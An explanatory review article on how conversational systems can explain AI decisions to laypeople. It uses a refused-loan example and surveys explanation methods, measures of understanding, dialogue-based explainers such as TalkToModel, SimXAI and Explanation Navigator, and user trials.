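# Explaining AI systems through dialogue to people who cannot follow their internals

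## What there is to explain and how understanding is measured

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It began with the expert systems of the 1980s and revived when machine learning produced models whose workings even their builders cannot follow. Researchers have since published hundreds of explanation methods, many of them for engineers debugging a model. Most of the people AI systems affect are laypeople, meaning that they have no training in machine learning, though they may be experts in another field, such as medicine. One proposal is to explain systems to them through dialogue, with the person and the system exchanging questions and answers until the person understands. Whether this works depends on what there is to explain and what counts as evidence that someone has understood it.

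### One refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to a bank for a loan. A model takes in her income, her debt and the length of her credit history and returns a score of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank approves applications that score 0.50 or more, so it turns her down, and she wants to know why.

If the model is a neural network, its internals consist of weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and activations, which are the values it computes from her data to produce the score. If the bank showed her all of them, she could, with enough patience, do the arithmetic and reach 0.35 herself. She would still not know why the score came out that way, for example whether her debt had mattered more than her short credit history, because no single weight stands for "debt". Her debt figure enters many sums, and each sum mixes it with the other features.

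An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit rating. The administrative court in Vienna ruled that the customer had a right to information including the mathematical formula behind the score, according to the Swiss legal commentary site CDBF. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, then set a different standard. Its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed step-by-step description of the procedure is enough, according to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling. The judgment leaves open which explanations people actually understand.

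### Two explanations of the same score

An attribution gives each input feature a share of the credit or blame for one prediction. For the loan applicant it might look like this:

0.50 (base) + 0.15 (income) − 0.25 (debt) − 0.05 (short credit history) = 0.35

The base is the model's average score over a reference group of applicants. In this example it equals the approval line only by coincidence. The additive property is that the base plus the shares equals the score. In symbols, *f*(*x*) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ, where *f*(*x*) is the score, φ₀ is the base and each other φ is the share of one feature.

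SHAP, the most common attribution method, calculates its shares using Shapley values, which come from game theory. Features enter the calculation one at a time, and each feature's share is the average change in the score when it enters, taken over all possible orders. Debt might lower the score by 0.20 when it enters first and by 0.30 when it enters after income, and averaging over every order gives its share of −0.25. The additive property follows because the changes in each order take the score from 0.50 to 0.35.

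A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Suppose the applicant owes 20,000 euros. A counterfactual might be that if she had owed 12,000 euros, and everything else had been the same, her score would have been 0.51 and the bank would have approved the loan. Methods of this type usually search for the smallest change that flips the decision. Several such changes may exist, and some are useless to her because she cannot make them, such as lengthening her credit history by next week.

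Each explanation supports some conclusions and leaves others open. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) uses the term "scope" for the conclusions that one can validly draw from an explanation. The attribution supports the conclusion that debt counted most and counted against her, but no conclusion about what would happen if she paid off part of it. The model might treat all debts above 15,000 euros alike, in which case repaying 4,000 would change nothing. The counterfactual gives her a target but does not show which factors weighed most in the original score.

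People can overlook these limits. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine laypeople about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. All nine correctly read what each explanation showed directly. But four took the sign and size of a feature's share as a guide to how changing that feature would move the score, and one reasoned that features with negative shares must have low values and needed raising. For the loan applicant, whose debt has the largest negative share, following that rule would mean borrowing more. Seven made the reverse mistake with the counterfactual and assumed that the features in the smallest change were the most important. Nine interviews are too few to show how common these errors are, but they show that people can read a chart correctly and still draw false conclusions from it.

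An explanation can be understood without being faithful. It is faithful to the extent that it matches what caused the model's output. If a bank clerk told the applicant that her income was too low when it had actually raised her score, she would understand him perfectly, but he would be wrong. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) illustrates the difference between faithfulness and usefulness. In one scenario, a 72-year-old woman asks a health app why it raised a concern and gets accurate blood-pressure averages and adherence percentages. She reads them twice and never mentions them to her doctor. In another, a travel assistant justifies its suggestion by citing a user's earlier remarks about his child and his love of the outdoors. He cannot know whether those remarks shaped the suggestion or whether the assistant assembled the reason afterwards. The scenarios are composites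 built to make an argument, so they are not evidence of how often such cases occur, but they show that an evaluation has to check both properties.

### Measures of understanding

From an explanation, a person forms a mental model, an internal picture of how the system works. Researchers cannot inspect this picture directly, so they use several indirect tests, which measure different things.

The simplest measure of understanding is self-rating, in which participants rate on a scale how well they understand the system. Another is comprehension questions, which have right answers. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) used eight such questions, with five options each, about a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The model's behaviour determined the correct option, so general knowledge about cyclists was not enough.

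In a simulation test, a person predicts what the model will do on inputs she has not seen. For example, a researcher could show the loan applicant a second customer with the same income and half the debt, and ask what score the model would give. The test is demanding, and an explanation of a single prediction may not be enough to pass it. Xuan and colleagues asked participants to predict a second applicant's score from explanations of the first applicant's score, to see who would recognise that the explanations did not apply to the second.

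Finding the model's errors requires knowing about the world as well as the model. Kruschel and colleagues deliberately trained their bicycle model on too little data, so it learned implausible patterns such as higher demand in strong wind. They then asked participants in which range of a feature the model went badly wrong, and compared participants' own forecasts with the true rental counts. Good forecasts alone would have proved little, since a person can forecast well from common sense about the weather, so they added the two sets of questions.

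Appropriate reliance means following an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, measured it by having people judge a loan application on their own, then showing them the AI's advice with explanations and letting them change their minds. People over-rely when they switch to wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. The share of correct final decisions can hide both errors. The credit model of Xuan and colleagues was right in 73 per cent of cases, so a person who accepted its every output would be right just as often without needing to understand anything. Reliance is also a measure for the loan officer, not for the applicant, who has no advice to follow. The relevant test for the applicant is whether she can state correctly what counted against her and what she could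 change or contest.

### Why self-ratings mislead

Self-ratings are easy to collect, and many studies use them, but people tend to overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002. They had people rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things such as zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the effect, recounts that their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. Rozenblit and Keil gave the name "illusion of explanatory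 depth" to people's belief that they can explain how something works in more depth than they can.

One proposed cause, described in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Similarly, a credit applicant who knows what a score is for and how a low one affects her may mistake this for understanding how the model arrived at hers.

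The illusion also appears with explanations of AI. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes work by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their understanding of a system lower once they had to apply it. The survey also cites a study in which explanations that exposed the model's workings raised measured understanding but had no significant effect on perceived understanding. Self-ratings can therefore miss real gains in understanding as well as show false ones. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that more explanatory material may simply make a system seem more trustworthy. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as answers from AI become easier to get, but nobody has yet measured this over time. If the prediction is right, a system that answers every question fluently could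 be especially likely to make people think they understand more than they do.

### The case for dialogue

The argument for dialogue starts from how people explain things to one another. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 social science publications and found that everyday explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her rather than approved her, debt is a reasonable answer. If she asks why a colleague with the same income and debt got a higher score, the answer has to be the credit history, which the attribution ranked last.

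Explanations are also selective. People don't want every cause of an event, so a good explainer picks one or two, preferring causes to statistics. The choice depends on the listener. Miller reports an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which participants read a police file on a man, George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. They tended to cite the circumstances if the partner already knew about George's character, and his character if the partner already knew the circumstances. The psychologist Denis Hilton concluded more generally that explaining is a form of conversation meant to close a gap in the other person's knowledge. It therefore follows the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative talk, which are to say what you have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs, keep to the point and be clear.

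Miller's example is an imagined program that classifies arthropods. A user asks why it labelled an image a spider rather than a beetle, and it answers that the animal has eight legs instead of six. She asks how it counted them, and it highlights the legs on the image. She then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and why it did not choose an octopus. It answers the octopus question by saying that it can only classify arthropods. The designer of a fixed chart would be unlikely to anticipate that question.

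This is a good argument that explanations should respond to the person, but a weaker argument for using chatbots to give them. The evidence concerns people explaining things to people, and Miller notes that a social explanation need not use natural language at all. He also suggests that a designer who wants to build trust should consider simplicity, generality and coherence alongside the likelihood of a cause, or even put them first. That advice can conflict with faithfulness, since "Your income was too low" is simple and coherent but false for this applicant.

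A more practical argument comes from the questions that users ask. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, sorted the questions that existing explanation methods can answer into nine categories and then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM about what their users wanted to know. Here are the categories with questions that the loan applicant might put:

| Category | The applicant's question | What could answer it |
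| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | What data did the model learn from? | A description of the training data |
| Output | What does a score of 0.35 mean? | A description of the output |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Accuracy figures |
| How | How does it judge applicants in general? | Feature weights or rules for the whole model |
| Why | Why did I get 0.35? | An attribution |
| Why not | Why was I not approved? | A counterfactual |
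| What if | What if I earned 200 euros more a month? | A rerun with the changed value |
| How to be that | What would get me approved? | A counterfactual |
| How to still be this | How far could my income fall before the result changed, had I been approved? | A rule that guarantees the result within limits |

The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 as specific to one product and grouped the remaining 24 into five further forms. The coverage is good, though designers rather than users reported the questions. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) later based a design procedure on the bank. A product team collects users' questions, then chooses explanation methods.

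No method in the table answers every question. A bank could put all of them on a dashboard, but then the applicant would have to know that "what would get me approved?" calls for a counterfactual. With a conversational explainer, she asks in her own words, and the system chooses a suitable method, runs it on the model and reports the result.

The system can also use Socratic questioning, asking the applicant which of her circumstances she thinks counted against her and letting her discover where her answer fails. Part of the method's appeal comes from research, summarised in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), which found that people learn more when they explain material to themselves and that doing so helps them overcome the illusion of explanatory depth. In another design, two AI systems argue before her, one defending the refusal and one attacking it, and she judges between them.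 If the model that scored her is a language model, she can also ask it for its reasons, but the answer is a self-report, and the fluency of a self-report is no evidence that it is faithful.

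## How a conversational explainer answers a question

Suppose the bank adds a conversational explainer to its website, and the refused applicant types, "Why was I refused, and what if I owed less?" The explainer has to work out what she is asking, choose an explanation method, run it on the credit model, put the result into words and keep enough of the exchange to interpret her next message. The credit model only turns applications into scores, and the explainer produces all the text she reads.

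### From the question to the reply

When she asks "Why was I refused", she could want an attribution or a counterfactual. Designers often choose between them in advance. For example, *Towards a Deeper Understanding* (Feustel, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) presents a loan explainer that answers any opening why-question with a bar chart of SHAP values.

To answer "What if I owed less?", the program needs a specific debt to give the model. It can ask the applicant for an amount, pick one itself, or search for the debt at which the decision changes. If it asks and she enters 16,000 euros, the program reruns the model on her application with that debt and everything else unchanged. Her score stays at 0.35 if the model treats all debts above 15,000 euros alike.

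The program can report this with a template, a prewritten sentence with gaps for the figures: "With a debt of 16,000 euros, your score would be 0.35." She replies, "And 12,000?" She doesn't mention a debt or a score, so the program has to carry over the applicant, the feature and the operation from the previous turn. The new run returns 0.51, and she learns that the bank would have approved the loan.

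An error in any of these steps can produce a fluent reply to a question she did not ask. If the program took 12,000 to be her income, the template would give the correct score for the wrong change. Feustel and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asks how the duration of a loan affects the chance of acceptance. The system replies, without mentioning duration, that lenders may look more favourably on large loans for home improvements or business expansion than on large loans for discretionary spending.

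The system took that reply from a set of prepared arguments about lending, which it offers after each attribution to explain why a feature matters. The arguments may be true of lenders in general, but they are not evidence of what this model learned. In an online study with 80 people, adding them raised agreement with the model's decisions and made the decisions seem more plausible, though the size of these effects differed between a loan scenario and a diabetes scenario. The researchers warn that the same arguments could persuade people to accept wrong decisions. In their earlier pilot, participants had largely agreed even with a model trained on reversed labels.

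### Translating questions into a grammar

TalkToModel was an early system that could handle free-form questions about a model. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes its three parts, which are a dialogue engine that interprets questions and words the replies, an execution component that computes the explanations, and a chat window. The engine used a formal grammar, which is a fixed set of operations with rules for combining them. A language model translated each question into an expression in this grammar, and the execution component ran it. In simplified form, the applicant's question might become "select her application, explain the score; select her application, set debt to 16,000, predict".

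The developers had to teach the translator the grammar by fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on pairs of questions and matching expressions. Each new dataset needed its own grammar and pairs. In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace this design, with separate modules for interpreting, managing and wording a dialogue, back to GUS, a 1977 program. The system handled follow-up questions with special operators, including one that reused the previous selection and another that repeated the previous operation. These operators suit a question like "And 12,000?" but could fail on looser references. In one conversation that Nguyen and colleagues reproduce, TalkToModel misread what "it" referred to and reached a wrong conclusion.

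TalkToModel's best reported parsing accuracy, the share of questions it translated correctly, was 76.8 per cent. If errors were independent, it would translate all three questions in a three-question conversation correctly less than half the time. The templates kept each reply true to the operation that had run, so although the applicant might have got the answer to a different question, its figures would have been the ones the explanation method returned.

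### Letting a language model call functions

In newer systems, the developers write a list of functions instead of a grammar. Each function is a small program that does one job, such as computing a counterfactual for a given applicant. The developers describe each function in plain language and list its arguments, the values it needs to run. A general-purpose language model receives these descriptions, the user's message and the conversation so far, and returns the names of the functions to run and the values for their arguments. It needs no fine-tuning for the task.

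In *Explainability Assistant*, Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a model that predicts an office building's electricity use. In one test case, the user types "Show id 38" and then asks, "What is the prediction and how to change it?" The correct output is two calls, one for the prediction on record 38 and one for counterfactuals on that record. The language model has to separate the two requests, interpret "how to change it" as a request for counterfactuals, and take the record number from the earlier turn.

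The researchers wrote 20 such cases by hand, then had two language models generate 80 more each and corrected those by hand. Adding the original 20 to each batch gave two sets of 100, on which they ran four language models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 94 and 93 per cent exactly right. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 scored between 74 and 79 per cent, no real improvement on TalkToModel's figure. TalkToModel's developers had used different questions and a different model, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that the gain depends on which language model calls the functions as well as on the switch from grammar to functions. The clearer advantage is the labour saved, since the team moved the system from electricity to heart disease by changing its configuration files.

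### A language model that never receives the results

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes the heart-disease version in detail. This version explains a small decision tree that uses 13 clinical measurements to predict whether a patient has coronary artery disease. The tree is right for 80 per cent of patients it was not trained on. The Explainability Assistant has twenty functions. Some compute SHAP attributions, counterfactuals and what-if changes. Others fetch a patient's record, report the model's accuracy, find patients it misclassified, summarise the data and the model, or count patients in a clinical subgroup.

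On each turn, the language model must return only a list of function calls and a short text saying what it is going to do. If a user asks for the prediction for patient 42 and the features that contributed most to it, the language model returns one call for the prediction and one for the feature contributions, with a sentence announcing both. The hospital's own server then runs the functions and displays the results in fixed templates. The language model never receives the results, and its history on later turns contains only the user's messages and the earlier calls.

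Barbu and colleagues call this rule Zero-Leakage. Its first purpose is privacy. The language model usually runs on another company's computers, and the rule keeps patient records and computed explanations off them, though whatever the user types still goes there. In the electricity version, the developers could choose to send summaries of the results to the language model. The heart-disease version removes that option.

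The rule also prevents invented results. A language model that never receives an attribution cannot misquote it, round it misleadingly or add a reason that the method did not return. The remaining danger is that the model makes the wrong call and the system correctly reports the result of that call. The user may notice, because the screen shows the announced plan and the calls next to the output. A bank using this design could not tell an applicant that her income had counted against her when its attribution was +0.15, unless the template was wrong.

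The drawback is that nobody adapts the wording to her. If she asks for the single main reason, she gets the standard attribution display; a participant in the team's small user study remarked that this kind of question returned a ranked table. She cannot ask for the result in simpler terms, because the language model does not have the result. Some follow-ups fail for the same reason. After an attribution that ranks debt first, she might well ask, "What if the biggest one were smaller?", but the language model has no record of which feature was biggest.

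The design depends on the language model making the right calls the first time, because it cannot detect a mistake by reading what the calls return. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 conversational turns. They started from a few hand-written cases, used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate more and GPT-5.5 to screen them, and then corrected every case by hand. Neither of these two stronger models was among the six tested. A turn counted as correct only if the model called the right functions with the right arguments, or rightly made no call.

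| Language model | All 343 turns | No call needed (97) | Detail missing (34) | Request conflicts with context (15) | Detail carried over (38) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 mixture of experts | 89.8% | 91.8% | 91.2% | 86.7% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 4 dense | 89.5% | 75.3% | 91.2% | 20.0% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.9% | 67.0% | 82.4% | 13.3% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.8% | 71.1% | 61.8% | 53.3% | 73.7% |
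| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.0% | 68.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72.0% | 69.1% | 64.7% | 40.0% | 63.2% |

The two Google Gemma models have almost the same overall score but fail in opposite situations. The mixture-of-experts version holds back when a request conflicts with the conversation, but it often loses a detail it should have carried over. The dense version keeps track of details but goes ahead when it should have stopped to ask. The applicant would be better off with the dense version for "And 12,000?" and with the mixture-of-experts version for a muddled request, where a confident answer about the wrong thing does more harm than a clarifying question.

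"What if I owed less?" counts as a question with missing details. GPT-5.4 mini handled only half of those turns correctly. When a user didn't name a patient, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek's model sometimes filled in patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so. In a bank, the same error would give the applicant an explanation of a stranger's score in an official-looking template.

Zero-Leakage also does not protect turns on which no function runs, because the user then sees only what the language model writes. Some models answered questions about treatment or referral, which the system cannot handle, by stringing together explanations of the patient's data as if they were medical advice. Others listed the available functions when they should have asked for the missing detail. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the text on these turns from 0 to 1. The Gemma mixture-of-experts model averaged 0.94, while the others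 averaged 0.73 to 0.80. It was also fast, typically responding in two seconds, but the team ran its user study on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which was more stable to operate but made a wrong move on 13 of the 15 conflicting requests.

### When the language model writes the answer

The alternative is to pass the results back to the language model and have it write the reply. It can give the applicant's debt as the main reason in one sentence, leave out the credit history unless she asks, and explain what a share is if she seems lost. This is much closer to how Miller found that people explain things, selectively and according to the listener, but the model can get the result wrong in any sentence it writes.

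A second 2025 study from the group behind the loan explainer compared template-based replies with ones written by a language model. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues took 20 questions that users had asked the template-based system about loans and diabetes risk. For each question, they gave a GPT-4-series model from OpenAI the prediction, the conversation and the computed explanation as text, and told it to use nothing else. Nine AI experts and 11 laypeople then rated both sets of replies from 1 to 5, though some may not have rated every reply.

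Both laypeople and experts found the language model's replies more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates. Laypeople's average rating for usefulness rose from 2.49 to 3.94, and experts' from 2.94 to 4.19. Experts rated the generated text lower on factual correctness, at 3.82 against 4.54 for the templates. Laypeople's ratings for correctness did not differ significantly (3.79 for the generated text and 3.59 for the templates), though the paper's abstract presents this as a higher rating.

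The experts' ratings depended heavily on the topic. They rated the two kinds of reply about equally for general knowledge about lending or diabetes, which the prompt already contained as sentences. For counterfactuals, the template averaged 4.49 and the generated text 3.68. For SHAP attributions, the averages were 4.55 and 2.35. The researchers found that many of these errors came from confusing which outcome a factor favoured. They had flipped the axis of the SHAP chart so that positive bars always pointed to the good outcome, and had explained this in the prompt, but the language model sometimes went back to the usual reading. This error would turn the applicant's debt from the main reason for her refusal into a point in her favour. Laypeople also rated the generated SHAP text lower for correctness, though not significantly, and still preferred it to the template.

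The SHAP result rests on only five generated replies and 20 expert ratings of them, and a technical fault hid the SHAP charts from some participants. Raters also disagreed about what was correct. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, even the three most consistent experts reached only 0.02 for factual correctness, and the three most consistent laypeople 0.04. The study used one language model, one prompt per question and an unusual chart. It gives good reason to expect that laypeople will not notice when a fluent reply gets a sign wrong, but it is weak evidence of how often today's models make that error.

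Nguyen and colleagues give a more recent estimate for SimXAI, a system that writes its own replies. It has 11 functions drawn from the question categories of Liao and colleagues. A language model with 8 billion weights decides whether to call a function, looks for missing arguments in the earlier conversation, asks the user for them if it finds none, and words the result. The model chose the right function for 86 to 96 per cent of test questions, depending on the dataset. This measure is more lenient than that of Barbu and colleagues because it ignores the arguments. When the researchers gave the model correct function outputs for 71 questions, its replies preserved them in 93.6 per cent of cases about sentiment analysis and 91.5 per cent of cases about heart rate.

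A paraphrase that preserves the attribution method's output may still be unfaithful to the credit model. Nguyen and colleagues stress that if the method misrepresents the model, even a perfect paraphrase repeats the misrepresentation.

Thirty laypeople answered questions about a diabetes model with the original TalkToModel and with a version in which SimXAI handled the conversation, while the model and the explanation methods stayed the same. They got 92.1 per cent of the questions right with SimXAI and 59.0 per cent with TalkToModel, and needed half as many turns for each correct answer. The systems' outputs could answer the questions, so the test shows that people obtained the information more reliably, but it is little evidence of whether they could use it to predict the model's behaviour. SimXAI both interpreted questions better and worded replies more freely, so the gain does not show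 that free wording helped. A system with the same interpreter and fixed templates might have done as well.

An error in about one reply in twelve is a lot for a refused applicant, who may contest the decision based on what she reads. A bank could reduce the risk by showing the figures or chart directly from the explanation method and letting the language model comment underneath. Xuan and colleagues built their Explanation Navigator this way, but to solve a different problem, which is that readers can draw the wrong conclusion even from correct figures.

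### Questions outside an explanation's scope

Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine laypeople and showed them three kinds of explanation for one applicant's score, at first one at a time. These were an attribution, a counterfactual, and individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. An ICE curve shows how one person's score would change as a single feature varies and everything else stays fixed. For the loan applicant, it would plot her score against every possible amount of debt and show the flat stretch above 15,000 euros.

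For each explanation, the researchers asked which features had affected the score most, whether a given feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if that feature increased, and what the applicant could do to get approved. No single explanation answers all four questions. Participants seldom noticed when an explanation lacked the answer, and instead reasoned from an assumption about how the chart worked. All nine, for instance, judged importance from the shape of the ICE curves and assumed that the steepest curve belonged to the most influential feature. But an ICE curve shows how the score would change if a feature's value changed, while an attribution compares the current value with a reference group. If the loan applicant's income were exactly average, its attribution could be close to zero even though a raise would increase her score sharply.

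Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", after the programmers' term "leaky abstraction" for a simplification that works until someone needs to know what it hides. The attribution compares the applicant with a reference group but hides the comparison. She can ignore it if she only wants to know what counted against her, but she has to take it into account if she wants to know what to change, and the chart doesn't indicate this.

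Participants still had trouble when the researchers put all three explanations on a dashboard and asked the four questions again, even though the dashboard contained all the answers. They tended to pick a favourite chart and stay with it. One had ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw a similar order in the attribution and took the match as proof that the curves showed importance. Another could not understand the increases and decreases in the attribution and kept relying on the curves for everything.

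Participants then used an ordinary conversational explainer, in which a language model chose a method to suit each question and a program ran it. They got the right explanations more easily but often kept their mistaken ideas about the earlier explanations. One participant had judged feature importance from the counterfactual and kept doing so even after reading an attribution, which does rank features. Another asked why importance could not come from the ICE curve and insisted on using it anyway. The chatbot had answered correctly but never mentioned that the earlier inference was wrong.

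The same thing could happen to the loan applicant if she shared one interviewee's rule that features with negative shares need raising. The rule is easy to believe because it happens to be sensible for her credit history, but it is wrong for her debt, which needs lowering. If she asks an ordinary explainer what would get her approved, and it replies that a debt of 12,000 euros would, she learns the right target for her debt. But the reply doesn't correct her rule, and she may apply it to the next negative share she sees.

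### Stating what an explanation leaves out

Research on teaching has found that learners give up a misconception more readily when a text states it, explains why it is wrong and offers a correct alternative than when the text gives only the correct information. The Explanation Navigator applies this to charts. It first identifies what the user wants to know, then checks whether the chart on the screen can support an answer. If so, the system answers from the chart. Otherwise, it explains why the chart can't support an answer, then presents another explanation that can, keeping the original chart in view.

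To make the check, the language model consults a knowledge base that the developers wrote in advance. For each explanation method, the knowledge base lists what the explanation is for, how the method produces it and which conclusions do not follow from it, including the mistakes from the interviews. According to the entry for attributions, the chart compares the applicant with an average one and does not predict what would happen if she changed something. With that entry, the system could tell the loan applicant that −0.25 means her debt lowered her score compared with other applicants, and that it does not show whether she should raise or lower the debt. The system would then show her the ICE curve for debt, where she could see that the score stays flat until her debt falls below 15,000 euros.

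Xuan and colleagues tested this online with 316 people, most of whom reported little knowledge of AI. Each person worked with either attributions or ICE curves. One group saw only the charts with a short description. A second group could also question a chatbot that pointed out when a chart could not be used to answer a question, but offered no alternative. A third used the full Navigator. After practising on two sample applicants, participants answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. They could answer four of them from the chart. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of those six that people got right.

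| Explanation | Chart only | Chatbot states the limit | Full Navigator | Gain of full Navigator over chart only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% | 37.0 points |
| ICE curve | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% | 44.2 points |

All the differences between the groups were statistically significant. The full Navigator also raised accuracy on the questions that the chart did answer, by 12.8 points for attributions and 13.4 for ICE curves. It had therefore not simply taught people to tick "cannot tell", which would have lowered their accuracy on these questions. It had no significant advantage here over the chatbot that only stated limits, as expected, since both versions answer in the same way when the chart is sufficient.

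The comparison with the chart-only group probably overstates the chatbots' benefit somewhat. Chatbot users were told to find out what the chart could and could not provide, had to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant, and spent about six minutes longer on the study. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer because their users had the same instructions and took about the same time. In that comparison, a second explanation added 16.0 points for attributions and 26.3 for ICE curves. People apparently understand the limit of one chart better when they see another chart that does answer their question.

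Only the nine interviews provide evidence that an ordinary conversational explainer fails to correct such mistakes, because no group in the online test used one. The researchers also did not test counterfactuals online or question people again after a delay. Even with the full Navigator, people missed more than a third of the questions that the chart could not answer. Some of these errors may be due to the system, which selected a suitable function for only 83 of the 100 queries that the researchers checked by hand.

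Such a check may often be needed. A language model sorted the conversations and classified 77.5 per cent of what people asked the two chatbots as going beyond the chart on the screen. That share is probably higher than it would be in a bank, because the instructions encouraged people to probe the chart's limits.

Users of the full Navigator were more than twice as good as the chart-only group at recognising what the charts could not show, but they did not rate the charts as significantly easier to understand. People whose chatbot only stated the charts' limits rated the attribution as less detailed than people who saw the same chart without a chatbot.

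## What trials of conversational explanation have found

TalkToModel's developers ran an early trial comparing conversation with a dashboard. According to He and colleagues' summary, most participants preferred the conversation and performed better with it. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) accept that participants preferred the conversation but object that the trial did not rigorously test whether they understood the model better. Most later trials therefore tested people once they could no longer consult the tool, or observed what they did with the model's advice.

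### Conversation compared with reading

In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) had human experts pose as an explanatory chatbot to find out whether one would be worth building. The explanation was a heatmap, an attribution that colours the parts of an image that counted most towards a network's answer. Sixty people discussed it with the experts, believing they were writing to a machine. Another 60 studied the same explanation alone for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation.

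Everyone took the same test before and after. It used three image-recognition networks, which classified 84, 72 and 57 per cent of images correctly. For each of five pictures, all three networks gave the same answer, and participants had to use the heatmaps to judge which network was the most accurate overall. For example, a network that recognised a Siamese cat by its head and body was probably more accurate than one that also relied on the background. Guessing would be correct 33 per cent of the time.

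Each participant saw heatmaps from one of two methods. With LIME, the share of correct choices rose from 38 to 53 per cent after a conversation and from 37 to 40 per cent after reading. With Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps people found easier to use, it rose from 82 to 92 per cent after a conversation and fell from 81 to 79 per cent after reading. After talking to an expert, people also rated their understanding about 1.3 points higher on a seven-point scale, and their trust in the heatmap method about 0.8 points higher. The readers' ratings changed much less. Many of the 397 questions people asked were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is, and readers who didn't know those basics could not ask about them.

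The researchers chose pictures on which the better network also had the more sensible heatmap. This is a fair way to test whether people can read heatmaps. But the added trust would be harmful if a heatmap misrepresented its network, and the trial did not include that case.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, repeated the test with real chatbots, 60 new participants and four heatmap methods. One group talked to LLaVA-1.5, a general model for images and text. A second talked to EMCEE, the same model after further training on artificial conversations about explanations, and a third only read. Averaged over the four methods, correct choices rose from 46 to 67 per cent with EMCEE, from 46 to 54 per cent with LLaVA-1.5 and from 45 to 47 per cent with reading. EMCEE's gains with LIME and Grad-CAM, 16 and 12 points, were about as large as those the human experts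 had achieved, but each of EMCEE's two gains was measured on only five people.

LLaVA-1.5, the weaker chatbot, produced less than half of EMCEE's gain in correct choices but about 60 per cent of its gain in self-rated understanding (0.8 points against 1.3). With 20 people in each group, this difference is only a hint, but it fits the earlier evidence that self-ratings mislead. Three annotators checked 30 answers from each chatbot and judged 83 per cent of EMCEE's and 72 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's to be factually correct. Despite EMCEE's errors, people's trust in the heatmap methods rose by almost a full point after they talked with it.

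In both of these trials, the readers had less information than the people who could ask questions. Mindlin and colleagues gave their two groups the same answers and varied only how people got them. Their model used details such as age and occupation to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Participants first guessed the model's output for a set of people, which gave a baseline for common sense alone. They then practised on altered versions of those cases, with the model's predictions and explanations. One group clicked on questions from a fixed list, such as which changes would switch the prediction, and the answers appeared in a chat window. The other group saw all the answers at once in a written report. In the final simulation test, both groups predicted the model's output for the original set without explanations.

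The groups had similar scores at the start, but the group that clicked on questions scored higher at the end (p = 0.004). The paper gives no average scores, but its test statistic implies that a random member of the question group would outscore a random member of the reading group about 65 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Self-rated understanding and confidence did not differ significantly between the groups.

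Participants in this trial chose questions rather than typing their own, so the gain cannot have come from free conversation. The researchers suggest that choosing a question made people think harder, and that the report overwhelmed its readers. They also compared the 15 people who improved most with the 15 who improved least. The most improved asked more questions and more often asked what would happen if a single feature changed, usually after finding out which features mattered most. Yet both groups rated the single-feature question the least useful. A system that offered only the explanations people liked would have dropped one that the most improved group used heavily, although that group may have asked more questions of every kind because they were more motivated.

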